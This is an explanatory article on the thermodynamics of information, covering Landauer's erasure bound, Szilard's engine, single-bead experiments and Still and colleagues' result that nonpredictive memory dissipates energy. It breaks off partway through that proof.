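# The energy cost of memory and of information that does not predict

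## What do work, heat and information mean for a device that remembers?

The thermodynamics of information is the branch of physics that studies how much energy it takes to store, change and discard information, and how much work information can yield. It grew out of a puzzle from 1867, when James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches single gas molecules and opens and shuts a small door at the right moments, so that a hot gas gets hotter and a cold gas colder without any work being done. The second law of thermodynamics rules that out. Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to one molecule in a box in 1929, and in 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that overwriting a memory takes work and gives off heat. *Thermodynamics of Information* (Parrondo, 2023) reviews that history and the modern theory. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) added a second source of energy loss,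 which is memory that has no bearing on what happens next.

Both results use a small stock of ideas from physics and information theory, and one very simple device is enough to introduce them.

### A bead in two dips

A one-bit memory can be modelled as a bead about a thousandth of a millimetre across, floating in water, that can rest in either of two dips separated by a barrier. The left dip stands for 0 and the right dip for 1. Sagawa (2017) uses a particle of this kind as the model in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*.

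The water is a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that they exchange heat with the bead without changing temperature. Water molecules strike the bead from all sides with energies of the order of kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT is about 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Still and colleagues note that one molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells, releases around twenty times as much. If the barrier between the dips is many kT high, the bead almost never hops over it and the bit lasts, but if the barrier is only a few kT high, the bead soon crosses it and the record is lost.

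The bead's energy can change in two ways. Something outside can reshape the dips while the bead stays put, and the energy this adds is work. The bead can also move to a place of different energy while the dips keep their shape, and the energy it takes from the water or gives to it is heat. If W is the work done on the device and Q is the heat flowing into it, the device's energy changes by ΔE = W + Q, which is the first law of thermodynamics. Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, split the energy change the same way for any device with a list of states. Work is the change in each state's energy, weighted by the state's probability, and heat is the change in each state's probability, weighted by the state's energy.

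Suppose the dips are level, the bead is equally likely to be in either, and the barrier is low enough for it to cross now and then. Someone suddenly raises the right dip by 2 kT. Half the time the bead is in that dip and gains 2 kT, so the average work is 1 kT. The bead then settles to equilibrium, where the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). It is now in the right dip only 11.9% of the time, and its average energy is 0.24 kT. The other 0.76 kT has gone into the water as heat.

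Raising the dip in many tiny steps, with a pause after each, does the same job but takes an average of 0.57 kT. This is the reversible way to do it. Sagawa defines a process as reversible if someone could restore the original probabilities without leaving any effect on the outside world. A change that is very slow compared with the time the device takes to settle is usually reversible, but not always, because the system must also stay in equilibrium throughout. If a wall confines a gas to the left half of a box, the gas expands irreversibly into the right half however slowly the wall is removed.

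### Uncertainty, in nats

Information theory supplies four quantities. With natural logarithms their unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

- Entropy, H[X] = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the uncertainty about the value of X. It is zero when the value is certain and ln 2 for a fair coin.
- Conditional entropy, H[X|Y] = −Σ p(x,y) ln p(x|y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one has learned Y.
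- Mutual information, I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y], is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Exchanging X and Y leaves it unchanged, and it is zero only when the two are independent.
- Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[p‖q] = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), is a measure of how far one set of probabilities p lies from another set q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree everywhere.

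Now suppose the bead copies a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the copy is wrong 5% of the time. The uncertainty about the signal is ln 2, or 0.6931 nats, before anyone reads the bead, and −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or 0.1985 nats, afterwards. The memory therefore holds the difference, about 0.495 nats. An error rate of 5% removes 29% of the information because nothing shows which readings are wrong, so every reading is slightly uncertain. At an error rate of 50% the memory holds no information, but at 100% it holds the full 0.6931 nats, because inverting every reading recovers the signal.

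Heat can cause error rates like this. In the two-state memory described in *Differential Landauer's principle* (Granger and Kantz, 2013), the recording device tilts the dips towards the side that matches the symbol, waits for the particle to settle, and levels them again. Heat can still push the particle to the wrong side. For the particle to settle on the correct side 95% of the time, the tilt has to create an energy gap of kT ln 19, or 2.94 kT. The paper's own example has the same 95% reliability, but one symbol turns up 80% of the time. The source then has only 0.500 nats of entropy, and the memory captures 0.341 of them.

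### Is this the entropy of physics?

The formula for H applies to any probabilities, including those of a horse race, so using it in an energy balance needs justification. Parrondo says plainly that equating H with thermodynamic entropy is wrong in general. If one follows every particle of an isolated system exactly, H never changes, whereas thermodynamic entropy is supposed to grow. But suppose an observer follows the device, ignores its correlations with the bath, and knows nothing about the bath except its average energy. Then H of the device, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, behaves as thermodynamic entropy should. By the second law, the device's entropy in nats can then fall only if heat of at least kT times the fall goes into the bath.

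Some physicists still dispute the step from equilibrium to nonequilibrium states. Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer (2017) tested it experimentally in *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form*. They held a silica bead in water with a feedback trap, which repeatedly measures the bead's position and applies the force that a chosen pair of dips would exert. They started the bead in one dip with probability 1/3 and in the other with probability 2/3, which gives an entropy of 0.64 nats, and measured the work needed to bring it to a single known dip. The work extrapolated to very slow operation was 0.58 ± 0.07 kT, compared with the predicted 0.64 kT.

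That one number is weaker evidence than it looks, because a full bit's worth of work, 0.69 kT, is only about one and a half error bars away. A second procedure gave better evidence: it covered the whole range from zero to one bit, and its results followed the curve of H with no adjustable parameter. The order of operations also mattered. Lowering the barrier first lets the bead spread irreversibly, and the process then takes kT ln 2 of work whatever the starting probabilities. To reach the lower figure, the experimenters had to stretch the dips until the unequal probabilities were the equilibrium ones, and only then lower the barrier.

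### What a known state is worth

Energy and entropy combine into one quantity, the nonequilibrium free energy:

F = (average energy) − kT × H.

The free energy F is defined for any probabilities over the device's states, in equilibrium or out of it. The second law is then W ≥ ΔF, where W is the work done on the device. Raising F by some amount takes at least that much work, and when F falls, the device can deliver at most that much work. Esposito and Van den Broeck show that a device has more free energy out of equilibrium than in equilibrium, and that the difference is kT times the relative entropy between the actual probabilities and the equilibrium ones.

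Two states with the same energy can therefore provide different amounts of work. Szilard's box, for example, contains one molecule and has a movable wall across the middle. If we know the molecule is on the left, we can let its impacts push the wall slowly to the right-hand end, and the expansion delivers kT ln 2 of work, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy comes from the heat bath, which keeps the molecule at a constant temperature.

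Suppose instead that nobody knows which side the molecule is on, and someone moves the wall to the right until a fraction v of the box lies to its left. If the molecule is on the left, the move yields kT ln(2v) of work. If it is on the right, the wall compresses it, and the yield is kT ln(2(1 − v)), which is negative. At even odds the average is ½kT ln(4v(1 − v)), which is below zero for every position except the starting one. Moving the wall to the left also loses work on average. The energy is available whichever side the molecule is on, but no single plan for moving the wall yields positive work on average unless the side is known.

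An imperfect record of the molecule's side yields less work than a perfect one, but more than no record. If the record is right 95% of the time, the average work is greatest when the wall slides until 95% of the box lies on the side where the record places the molecule. The average yield is then kT(0.95 ln 1.9 + 0.05 ln 0.1), or about 0.495 kT, which equals kT times the mutual information in the copying example. This is a case of a general rule that Parrondo derives, that a measurement can increase the average work extracted by at most kT times the mutual information. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to make the record and erase it.

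Free energy can also be wasted. If someone removes the wall and lets the molecule roam, the box ends in the same final state but delivers no work. This kind of loss is called dissipation, and it equals the work put into a device minus the free energy the device gains. (Work that a device delivers counts as negative.) In the example of the suddenly raised dip, the work was 1 kT. The device's free energy rose from −0.693 kT to −0.127 kT, a gain of 0.566 kT, so the operation dissipated 0.434 kT. All of this loss occurred after the jump, as the bead settled, because the jump itself raised the free energy by the full 1 kT.

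Heat can flow into the water without any dissipation. Raising the dip slowly also sends 0.328 kT of heat into the water, which is exactly kT times the fall in the device's entropy. This slow operation dissipates nothing, because lowering the dip again just as slowly draws the heat back out of the water and returns all the work.

### What counts as a memory

The account so far holds whether or not anyone reads the bead. In physics, a memory is any physical state that is correlated with something outside it, and the amount of information it holds is the mutual information between the two. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (2024) similarly defines a memory system as one whose present state carries information about the outside world at some other time. The paper describes this definition as a stipulation that is broader than ordinary usage.

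Footprints and lunar craters count as memories. Rovelli's *Memory and entropy* (2020) describes a room in which fast, heavy balls occasionally hit pendulums that hang almost still. A pendulum swinging widely is a trace of a recent collision, although nobody installed it as a recorder, and friction slowly erases the trace. On his account, a trace is a configuration out of equilibrium that lasts because the system returns to equilibrium slowly. In Granger and Kantz's quantitative version of this idea, the average relative entropy between a memory's recorded states and its equilibrium state must be at least as large as the information stored. The bead with the 5% error rate meets that bound exactly, at 0.495 nats. Although recording leaves the memory out of equilibrium, it isn't inherently wasteful and can in principle be reversible.

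Some physicists want a stricter definition of memory. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, imagine a meter set in advance, by calculation, to show how many particles will have crossed a gap, without any contact with the particles. They deny that it is a memory, because the slightest change in the particles' starting positions would make it wrong. They require a memory to interact with what it records and to work for many possible histories. Mutual information already addresses part of this concern, because it is defined over a range of possible cases, and a meter with one fixed setting shares no information with particles that might have behaved differently. The definitions still disagree when a common cause correlates two things that never interact. The broad definition is the useful one for questions about energy, because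 the free energy of a correlated pair depends on their joint probabilities and not on how the correlation arose.

### Changing a memory and holding the wrong contents

The minimum energy needed to change a memory depends on the entropy of the device's own states before and after the change, whatever those states represent. Lowering that entropy by one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is Landauer's bound. Blanking a disk full of coin-toss results therefore releases the same minimum heat as blanking a disk full of weather readings if their entropies are equal.

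The other question is how much energy a device loses by storing the wrong information. This matters when the signal that the device tracks also does work on it, for example by setting the heights of the two dips. Any information the device's state holds about the signal's present value that does not help predict the next value then causes dissipation when the signal changes.

Still and colleagues' lower bound on the heat a device gives off is the sum of two terms, one for the change in the device's entropy and one for dissipated work. When a bit is reset slowly enough, no work is dissipated. The work is stored as free energy and can be recovered by letting the bit randomise slowly, whereas dissipated work cannot be recovered. Either term can also contribute without the other. Resetting a bit with no signal acting on it involves only the entropy term. A sensor that follows a fluctuating signal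 for an hour and ends with the entropy it started with has erased nothing on balance, but it may have dissipated work every time the signal moved.

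## Why does erasing a memory cost energy, and has the cost been measured?

Landauer wanted to know how little power a computer could run on. In his 1961 paper, the answer depended on one operation, setting a bit to 0 whatever it held before. This operation is logically irreversible, meaning that the input can't be recovered from the output. The bit ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1. Many ordinary logic gates are also irreversible. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs.

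### From the second law to kT ln 2

The bead is equally likely to be in either of its two level dips, so its entropy is ln 2. After a perfect reset it is certainly in the left dip, so its entropy is zero. (The bead also jitters within whichever dip it occupies, but the dips are identical, so the jitter doesn't affect the change in entropy.) By the second law, this decrease requires at least kT ln 2 of heat to go into the water. The dips end with the shape they started with, so the bead's average energy is unchanged, and resetting the bit must therefore take at least kT ln 2 of work. At 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

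In a slow reset, the work goes into confining the bead to one dip. The operator first lowers the barrier until the bead wanders over both dips, then tilts the floor to the left, which gradually confines the bead to that side, and finally raises the barrier again and levels the floor. While the tilt grows, thermal kicks keep pushing the bead back up the slope, and the operator works against them as a piston works against a gas. Halving the volume available to a one-molecule gas takes kT ln 2 of work.

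Any manipulation that uses no record of where the bead started requires the squeeze. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, traces this to the laws of motion. A memory and its surroundings together follow reversible laws, under which two different states never become one. If the memory ends in the same state whichever value it held, the difference must therefore persist in untracked details of the water's motion. It usually takes the form of heat, although it could be another kind of disorder in the surroundings.

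For a memory with identical dips, the general form of the bound is

heat released ≥ kT × (entropy before − entropy after),

and a full kT ln 2 is only the case of a perfectly random bit and a perfect reset.

| Operation | Entropy before | Entropy after | Minimum heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a random bit | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 kT |
| Reset a random bit, succeeding 90% of the time | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 kT |
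| Reset a bit that is 1 only 10% of the time | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 kT |
| Reset a random bit, using a copy that is wrong 5% of the time | 0.199 (given the copy) | 0 | 0.199 kT |
| Reset a bit whose value is known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Erasing a biased bit takes less energy only if the procedure suits the bias, as Gavrilov and colleagues found with their bead at odds of one to two. When a copy of the memory is kept, the minimum energy depends on the entropy of the memory and copy together. Before erasure, this is the entropy of the copy plus 0.199 nats of remaining uncertainty about the memory. Afterward, it is the entropy of the copy alone. If the copy is perfect, a machine can erase the memory by subtracting the copy from it and can undo this by adding the copy back, so the minimum is zero.

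The last row can be misleading. Someone who knows that a bit is 0 but resets it by the ordinary procedure must still do kT ln 2 of work, because the bead spreads out as soon as the barrier drops. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand into an empty chamber and then pumping it back. The reset makes the bit no more certain than it was, so all of the work is dissipated.

### Keeping a bit

The bound applies when entropy falls, and storing a bit unchanged does not lower entropy. The bead rests at the bottom of its dip, exchanging energy with the water but releasing none on average. In the memory described in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012), the typical wait before a thermal jump is about one second multiplied by exp(barrier/kT). A barrier of 8 kT therefore keeps the bit for about 3,000 seconds,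 and by the same formula 40 kT would keep it for about seven billion years.

Raising the barrier needn't use up any energy overall either. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, calculated that when the laser that forms the dips is slowly turned up, making them steeper and the barrier higher, the bead gives off heat, and that it takes up the same amount when the laser is later turned down. Stable storage ties up some energy, but there is no minimum amount that must be used to maintain it.

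### Szilard's engine and who pays

Szilard's box yields kT ln 2 of work to anyone who knows which side its molecule is on. Run as an engine, it goes through a cycle:

1. Insert a wall in the middle of the box.
2. Record which half holds the molecule.
3. Attach a weight on the appropriate side, so that the molecule lifts it while pushing the wall to the far end.
4. Take out the wall.

The box is back where it began, and heat from the surroundings has turned into work. If nothing else had changed, this would violate the second law. But the record from step 2 is still there, and over many cycles it is L half the time and R half the time. The next cycle needs a blank memory, and erasing a random bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, the amount the engine has just produced. The operator can't reduce this work by checking the record against the molecule, because after the expansion the molecule can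 be anywhere in the box and its position is no longer correlated with the record.

For much of the twentieth century, physicists thought that measurement, rather than erasure, required the energy. They read Szilard as saying so, and Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor attributed the requirement to the light needed to see the molecule. Bennett argued that measurement need not use up any energy. A memory element starts in a standard state and moves to L or R according to where the molecule is. This copies the molecule's position onto a blank register, and such a copy can be reversed exactly. He also notes that Szilard's paper is ambiguous, because in its detailed mathematics the entropy increase occurs in the resetting step.

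Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed that the split between the two steps depends on how the memory is built. Let H be the entropy of the record, I the mutual information between the record and the thing measured, and ΔF the average free energy of the memory when it holds a definite result, minus its free energy when blank. Their bounds are

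- work to measure ≥ ΔF − kT(H − I),
- work to erase ≥ kTH − ΔF,
- the two together ≥ kTI.

Both H and ΔF cancel in the total. In the symmetric memory Bennett had in mind, ΔF is zero, so an accurate measurement takes no energy and erasure takes kT ln 2. Sagawa and Ueda's counterexample is a memory made of a one-molecule gas in a box with an off-centre partition. The memory holds 0, which is also the blank state, when the molecule is in the left compartment, and 1 when it is in the right.

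| Left compartment's share of the box | Work to measure | Work to erase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.693 kT | 0.693 kT |
| 4/5 | 0.693 kT | 0 | 0.693 kT |
| 9/10 | 1.099 kT | −0.405 kT | 0.693 kT |

In the middle row, the operator starts the erasure by sliding the partition to the centre. If the molecule is on the left, this compresses it and takes 0.470 kT of work. If it is on the right, it expands and returns 0.916 kT, so the average gain is 0.223 kT. The operator then removes the partition and compresses the gas into the left four fifths of the box, which takes 0.223 kT, so erasure takes no net work on average. But recording a 1 in the first place, which happens half the time, takes 1.386 kT, because the molecule has to be moved from the larger compartment into the smaller one. The measurement therefore stores free energy in the memory, which the erasure uses.

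The same balance holds for a record that is wrong 5% of the time. Measuring and erasing together take at least 0.495 kT, which equals the most work one can extract from the box with such a record. Bennett's account is right for the memory he considered, but in general only the total has a minimum, and a designer can shift energy use from one step to the other. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011), a later review by Sagawa and Ueda, attributes the mutual information term in that total to the measuring step.

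### Computing without erasing

Logical reversibility depends on how inputs map to outputs, while thermodynamic reversibility depends on how the physical process is carried out, so a process can have either one without the other. Slowly resetting a random bit is logically irreversible because it merges two inputs into one output. Yet it dissipates no energy, since running it backwards returns the work, though not the original bit. Any logically reversible step wastes energy if it is done quickly.

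Logically irreversible operations can waste energy. An AND gate that overwrites two random inputs with its single output lowers their entropy from 1.386 to 0.562 nats, so it must release at least 0.824 kT of heat. The situation is usually worse in a working computer because the data are not random. The program and its input determine every intermediate value, so by this accounting erasing one does not lower entropy, and all the heat released is waste.

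Bennett, building on his own work of 1973, points out that any computation that keeps a copy of its input can avoid erasure if it is rewritten as a sequence of logically reversible steps. The machine runs forward, recording whatever each step would have discarded, and copies the answer onto a blank register. Then it runs backwards, and each step undoes its own entry in the record, until only the input and the answer remain. This takes more steps and more blank memory than the original program, though Bennett says it doesn't have to take much more of either. If someone later wants to use the input's space for an unrelated problem, the input has to be erased then.

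Bennett cites two kinds of model in which hardware could do this while dissipating negligible energy. In Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli's design, hard spheres perform logic by colliding, and they dissipate no energy, but only if they are completely isolated from heat. Brownian machines can operate in the presence of heat. They jiggle back and forth along the path of the computation while a weak force pulls them forward, and the energy dissipated per step approaches zero as the force does. Bennett's natural example is the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, which takes reversible steps and runs forward mainly because the cell removes one of the products. These models mostly ignore outright errors, and Bennett described the thermodynamics of error correction as a subject in its infancy.

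### Measurements on single beads

Nobody tested the bound directly for fifty years, partly because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to detect in a drop of water. In 1997 Ken Sekimoto proposed calculating the heat instead. An experimenter who controls the shape of the dips and films the bead can use its path to calculate the work done on it and the heat it gives off.

Bérut and colleagues used this method in 2012. They held a silica bead two micrometres across with a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, so the bead in effect sat in a pair of dips. To erase, they lowered the barrier between the dips from above 8 kT to 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the sample cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the chosen dip with steadily growing force, stopped the cell, and raised the barrier again. The mean heat released, typically averaged over more than 600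 cycles, fell as the dragging phase grew longer and levelled off near kT ln 2. Single cycles often released less heat than that, and some absorbed heat, because thermal fluctuations can carry the bead across the barrier. The bound allows this because it applies only to the average.

The experiment had some weaknesses. The bead ended in the right dip at most about 95% of the time, because it could hop back while the barrier was still rising. The 2015 account therefore compared the average heat from only the successful runs with the full kT ln 2. That approximation is reasonable only at high success rates. In the slowest runs, which lasted 40 seconds, the success rate was 80%, and the bound for a reset with that success rate is 0.19 kT. The successful runs averaged 0.59 kT, and all runs together averaged 0.26 kT. The heat also included only the contribution of the drag. In simulations, the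 rest was around a tenth of the bound.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) dealt with most of this in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They held a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across in the kind of trap that Gavrilov and colleagues used later, updating the force every 10 milliseconds. Because software creates the dips in such a trap, they could make the barrier 13 kT high, enough for complete erasure. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but left out the tilt, so the particle ended on a random side. Extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, the erasing cycle took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work and the control took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the more informative result because it shows that the work comes from reducing two possibilities to one and that moving the barrier adds almost nothing.

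### Dips of different sizes

Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*, also built a version of Sagawa and Ueda's lopsided memory. They made one dip η times as wide as the other and started the bead in each dip half the time. The predicted minimum work is kT(ln 2 − ½ ln η) for erasing into the wider dip and kT(ln 2 + ½ ln η) for erasing into the narrower one. At η = 4, the minimum for erasing into the wider dip is zero, as in the four-fifths memory.

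| Experiment | Operation | Work in the slow limit | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Reset, equal dips | 0.72 kT (heat) | 0.693 kT |
| Jun and colleagues | Reset, equal dips | 0.71 ± 0.03 kT | 0.693 kT |
| Jun and colleagues | Same cycle, no reset | 0.05 ± 0.03 kT | 0 |
| Gavrilov and Bechhoefer | Reset, equal dips | 0.72 ± 0.08 kT | 0.693 kT |
| Gavrilov and Bechhoefer | Reset into a dip twice as wide | 0.25 ± 0.07 kT | 0.347 kT |

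The last result is well below kT ln 2 but does not violate the second law. Left to itself, the bead would be in the narrow dip only a third of the time. A bead that starts there half the time is out of equilibrium, so its starting state holds extra free energy that supplies part of the energy needed for erasure. On average the bead also ends with more room to jitter in, so its total entropy falls by less than ln 2. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) reports simulations of lopsided memories in which the free-energy change, rather than kT ln 2, also sets the limit.

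Gavrilov and Bechhoefer's first attempt to get this result failed. Their procedure lowered the barrier immediately, and the work stayed above the prediction however slowly they went, because the bead leaked from the crowded narrow dip into the wide one, like gas through a valve between two tanks at different pressures. For two plain boxes with η = 2, this procedure takes kT ln(3/2), or 0.405 kT, while the best one takes 0.347 kT. The successful procedure made the dips equal, merged them, erased the bit, and then restored the wide dip. Both procedures perform the same logical operation, so the difference in work comes entirely from the physical process.

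### Erasing quickly

All these figures describe the limit of infinitely slow operation. Real erasures take a finite time τ, and for a bead in thick fluid the work in the best case is

W = kT(ln 2 + B/τ),

where B is a time comparable to how long the bead would take to diffuse from one dip to the other. The form of the extra term comes from friction. Dragging a bead a distance L in time τ needs a force proportional to L/τ, so the energy lost is proportional to L²/τ, and halving the time doubles the loss. In the experiment of Bérut and colleagues, B was 8.15 seconds. A 10-second reset therefore took about 1.5 kT, and getting within 10% of the bound would take nearly two minutes.

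A lighter device with less friction is much faster. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny cantilever in air that swings 1,090 times a second. Electrical feedback created the two dips and a barrier of 12.5 kT. For slow erasures they found the same law, with B equal to 4.2 swings, or about 3.9 milliseconds. An erasure lasting twenty swings, around 18 milliseconds, takes only 0.90 kT of energy.

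The law stops holding once τ is shorter than about two swings, the time the cantilever needs to exchange energy with the air. The work then cannot leave as heat during the operation, so the cantilever warms up, and a simple ramp of the dips soon fails more than 10% of the time. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to find better sequences, then ran them on the real device. These failed between 0.1% and 1% of the time, and in an erasure lasting one swing they used a quarter as much work as the simple ramp. As erasures got faster, the work also rose much less steeply than the slow-erasure law predicts. The team compared the measured work with that of an idealised scheme in which a demon reads the bit, moves the cantilever only if it is on the wrong side, and later uses work to clear its own memory. In fast operation this scheme takes kT(1 + 1.1/τ), with τ in swings,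 and the measured values are slightly higher. The leading 1 replaces ln 2 because compressing a gas takes more work when its heat cannot escape. Nobody has proved that the learned sequences are the best possible.

### A memory chip and a quantum gas

A well-chosen laboratory memory can approach Landauer's bound when it is erased slowly, but some memories cannot approach it at any speed. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon DRAM cell, the type of circuit used for a computer's working memory. It stores a bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. At 300 kelvin they counted single electrons entering and leaving the capacitor, repeating the cycle 1,998 times in the run they describe in detail. The heat stayed above the bound at every setting, even though the team gave each step all the time it needed.

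This is because the cell has only one dip. Changing the voltage slides the dip sideways but never splits it in two, so no voltage makes "half the cells charged, half uncharged" an equilibrium state. As soon as a reset begins, the stored charge moves quickly towards the middle and loses its energy. That energy grows with the square of the charge separating 0 from 1. In the run described in detail, the two states sat 3.7 electrons either side of the midpoint, for which the paper's formula gives about 4.3 kT of heat, six times the bound. A smaller separation would waste less energy but produce more errors. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in most circuits made of transistors and capacitors.

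Quantum versions of the principle have also had tests. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) covers experiments on a trapped calcium ion and on nuclear spins. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, went to much larger systems. They prepared two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms that could exchange atoms, abruptly cut the link, and followed the difference in quantum phase between the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings. What they checked was an equation. When the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the system, it reads

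heat released/kT − fall in the system's entropy = I + D.

Here I is the mutual information that has built up between the system and its surroundings, and D is the relative entropy between the surroundings' final state and their initial thermal state. The experiment needed a more general version of the equation because its two parts were correlated from the start, and the measured terms agreed with the theory. This is good evidence that the theory relates these terms correctly in a complicated quantum system, but the experiment did not measure the energy needed to erase a bit, since nothing was reset and very little energy was transferred.

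### Does the principle assume what it sets out to prove?

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected in 1999 that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the argument against Maxwell's demon. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, the law already guarantees that it fails, without any further principle about information. If the demon does not obey the law, no principle about the energy needed for erasure can be trusted to stop it. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) reports a related complaint, that the principle has no independent proof and that its defenders either assume the second law or offer single examples in which the principle appears to hold.

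Bennett grants that the dilemma has "some justice" and that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he defends it as an explanation. Physicists as good as von Neumann, Gabor and Brillouin believed that every elementary act of handling information dissipates about kT of energy, and Landauer's principle shows why that is wrong. It also shows where in a particular machine's cycle the gain disappears, whereas saying only that the machine would violate the second law does not.

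The derivation from the second law is plainly circular, but the charge is weaker against Sagawa and Ueda's proof, which starts from the laws of motion. Reversible motion leaves the total entropy of memory and bath unchanged if one follows every detail. Any fall in the memory's entropy must then reappear in the bath or in correlations between the two, and a bath that began in thermal equilibrium cannot take up entropy without taking up at least kT times as much energy. The same reasoning shows that I and D in the quantum equation are zero or positive. A critic can reply that assuming a thermal, uncorrelated bath brings in the second law, and to some extent it does. But that assumption is narrower than the law itself, and it can fail. Aimet and colleagues note that with initial correlations the left-hand side of their equation can be negative.

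Earman and Norton also proposed a way for the demon to avoid dissipating energy. Its program branches after the measurement. If the record is R, the demon follows a routine that lifts the weight and then changes the bit, known to be R, to L. If the record is L, it follows a routine that lifts the weight and leaves the bit alone. Each routine is logically reversible, so neither seems to require dissipation. Bennett replied that both routines end by returning to the same first instruction. Two different states of the machine then have the same successor, which is an erasure even though the program has no explicit erase instruction. He seems to be right about this, since a machine that kept the two routines apart would still contain the record.

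Norton's later objection about fluctuations is harder to dismiss. In the standard accounts, every step except erasure can proceed slowly without dissipating energy. At the scale of molecules, however, thermal motion undoes any step that nothing drives forward. Bennett himself cites Richard Feynman's result that a catch that dissipates energy E in closing springs open again with probability exp(−E/kT). For 19 to 1 odds that a single step stays done, E must be 2.94 kT, over four times Landauer's bound. This requirement applies to measuring and copying as much as to erasing.

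A machine can avoid using that much energy at each step if it can move randomly back and forth between states. Imagine a million states in a row at the same energy, with a final state lower by E. The odds of finding the machine in the final state are exp(E/kT) divided by a million, so odds of 19 to 1 require 16.8 kT for the entire computation. The computation is slow, though, because a random walk of that length takes on the order of a trillion moves. Fluctuations therefore set no fixed minimum energy for each logical step, but they do prevent a machine from being both fast and reliable without using energy. The control experiment by Jun and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because its 0.05 kT excludes the energy used by the camera, computer and electrodes that moved the dips on schedule.

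If the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and independent of the memory, lowering the memory's total entropy, including the jitter within each of its states, releases on average an amount of heat equal to at least kT times the decrease. The popular claim that erasing a bit takes kT ln 2 of energy in any memory is false for memories with lopsided dips. It is also false that erasure is the only step at which a demon must expend energy. Because the bound on average heat assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, it cannot serve as an independent foundation for the second law.

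## Why does remembering what does not predict waste energy?

A device that follows an unpredictable signal can lose energy each time the signal changes. Still and colleagues proved in 2012 that the average loss equals kT times the difference between the information the device's state carries about the signal's present value and the information it carries about the next value. The proof takes a few lines, and the result can be checked numerically with the bead in two dips.

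### A signal and a device that follows it

A signal x takes a new value at each tick of a clock, and a device with states s responds to it. The device's energy E(s, x) depends on both. For the bead, s is the dip it sits in and x determines which dip is lower. Each tick has two parts:

1. In the work step, the signal changes from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ and does work on the device, which stays in state sₜ.
2. In the relaxation step, the signal stays at xₜ₊₁ while the device moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and exchanges heat with the bath.

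Gavin Crooks, one of the paper's four authors, had used a scheme of this kind in 1998. Theories of driven systems usually assumed that the experimenter knows exactly how the system is driven. The 2012 paper lets the driving be random, because a protein in a cell has no fixed schedule to respond to. The signal can follow any statistical pattern, known or unknown. The device starts in equilibrium, its next state depends only on its current state and the current signal, and it cannot influence the signal.

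Three quantities describe what the device's state reveals about the signal:

- Instantaneous memory, I[sₜ; xₜ], is the information the state carries about the signal's present value.
- Instantaneous predictive power, I[sₜ; xₜ₊₁], is the information the same state carries about the signal's next value.
- Nonpredictive information is the memory minus the predictive power.

Still and colleagues also call the nonpredictive information "nostalgia", because it concerns a past that has no bearing on what comes next. In *Nostalgia Just Became a Law of Nature* (Nautilus, 2015), Simon DeDeo of Indiana University recalls hearing Susanne Still announce the result in a 2011 lecture and admires the poetry of the name. Crooks, in a short note on *Thermodynamics of prediction* (2012), says the paper combines machine-learning ideas from Still and Anthony Bell with nonequilibrium thermodynamics from David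 Sivak and himself.

### The proof

For a device driven by a signal, the entropy that enters the nonequilibrium free energy is H[s|x], the uncertainty about the device that remains once one knows the signal's present value, because anyone trying to get work out of the device can look at the signal first. With angle brackets for an average over everything random,

F = ⟨E(s, x)⟩ − kT H[s|x].

In the work step only the signal moves, so the average work is

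W = ⟨E(sₜ, xₜ₊₁)⟩ − ⟨E(sₜ, xₜ)⟩.

The free energy changes by

ΔF = ⟨E(sₜ, xₜ₊₁)⟩ − ⟨E(sₜ, xₜ)⟩ − kT (H[sₜ|xₜ₊₁] − H[sₜ|xₜ]).

Dissipation is W − ΔF. The energy terms cancel, which leaves

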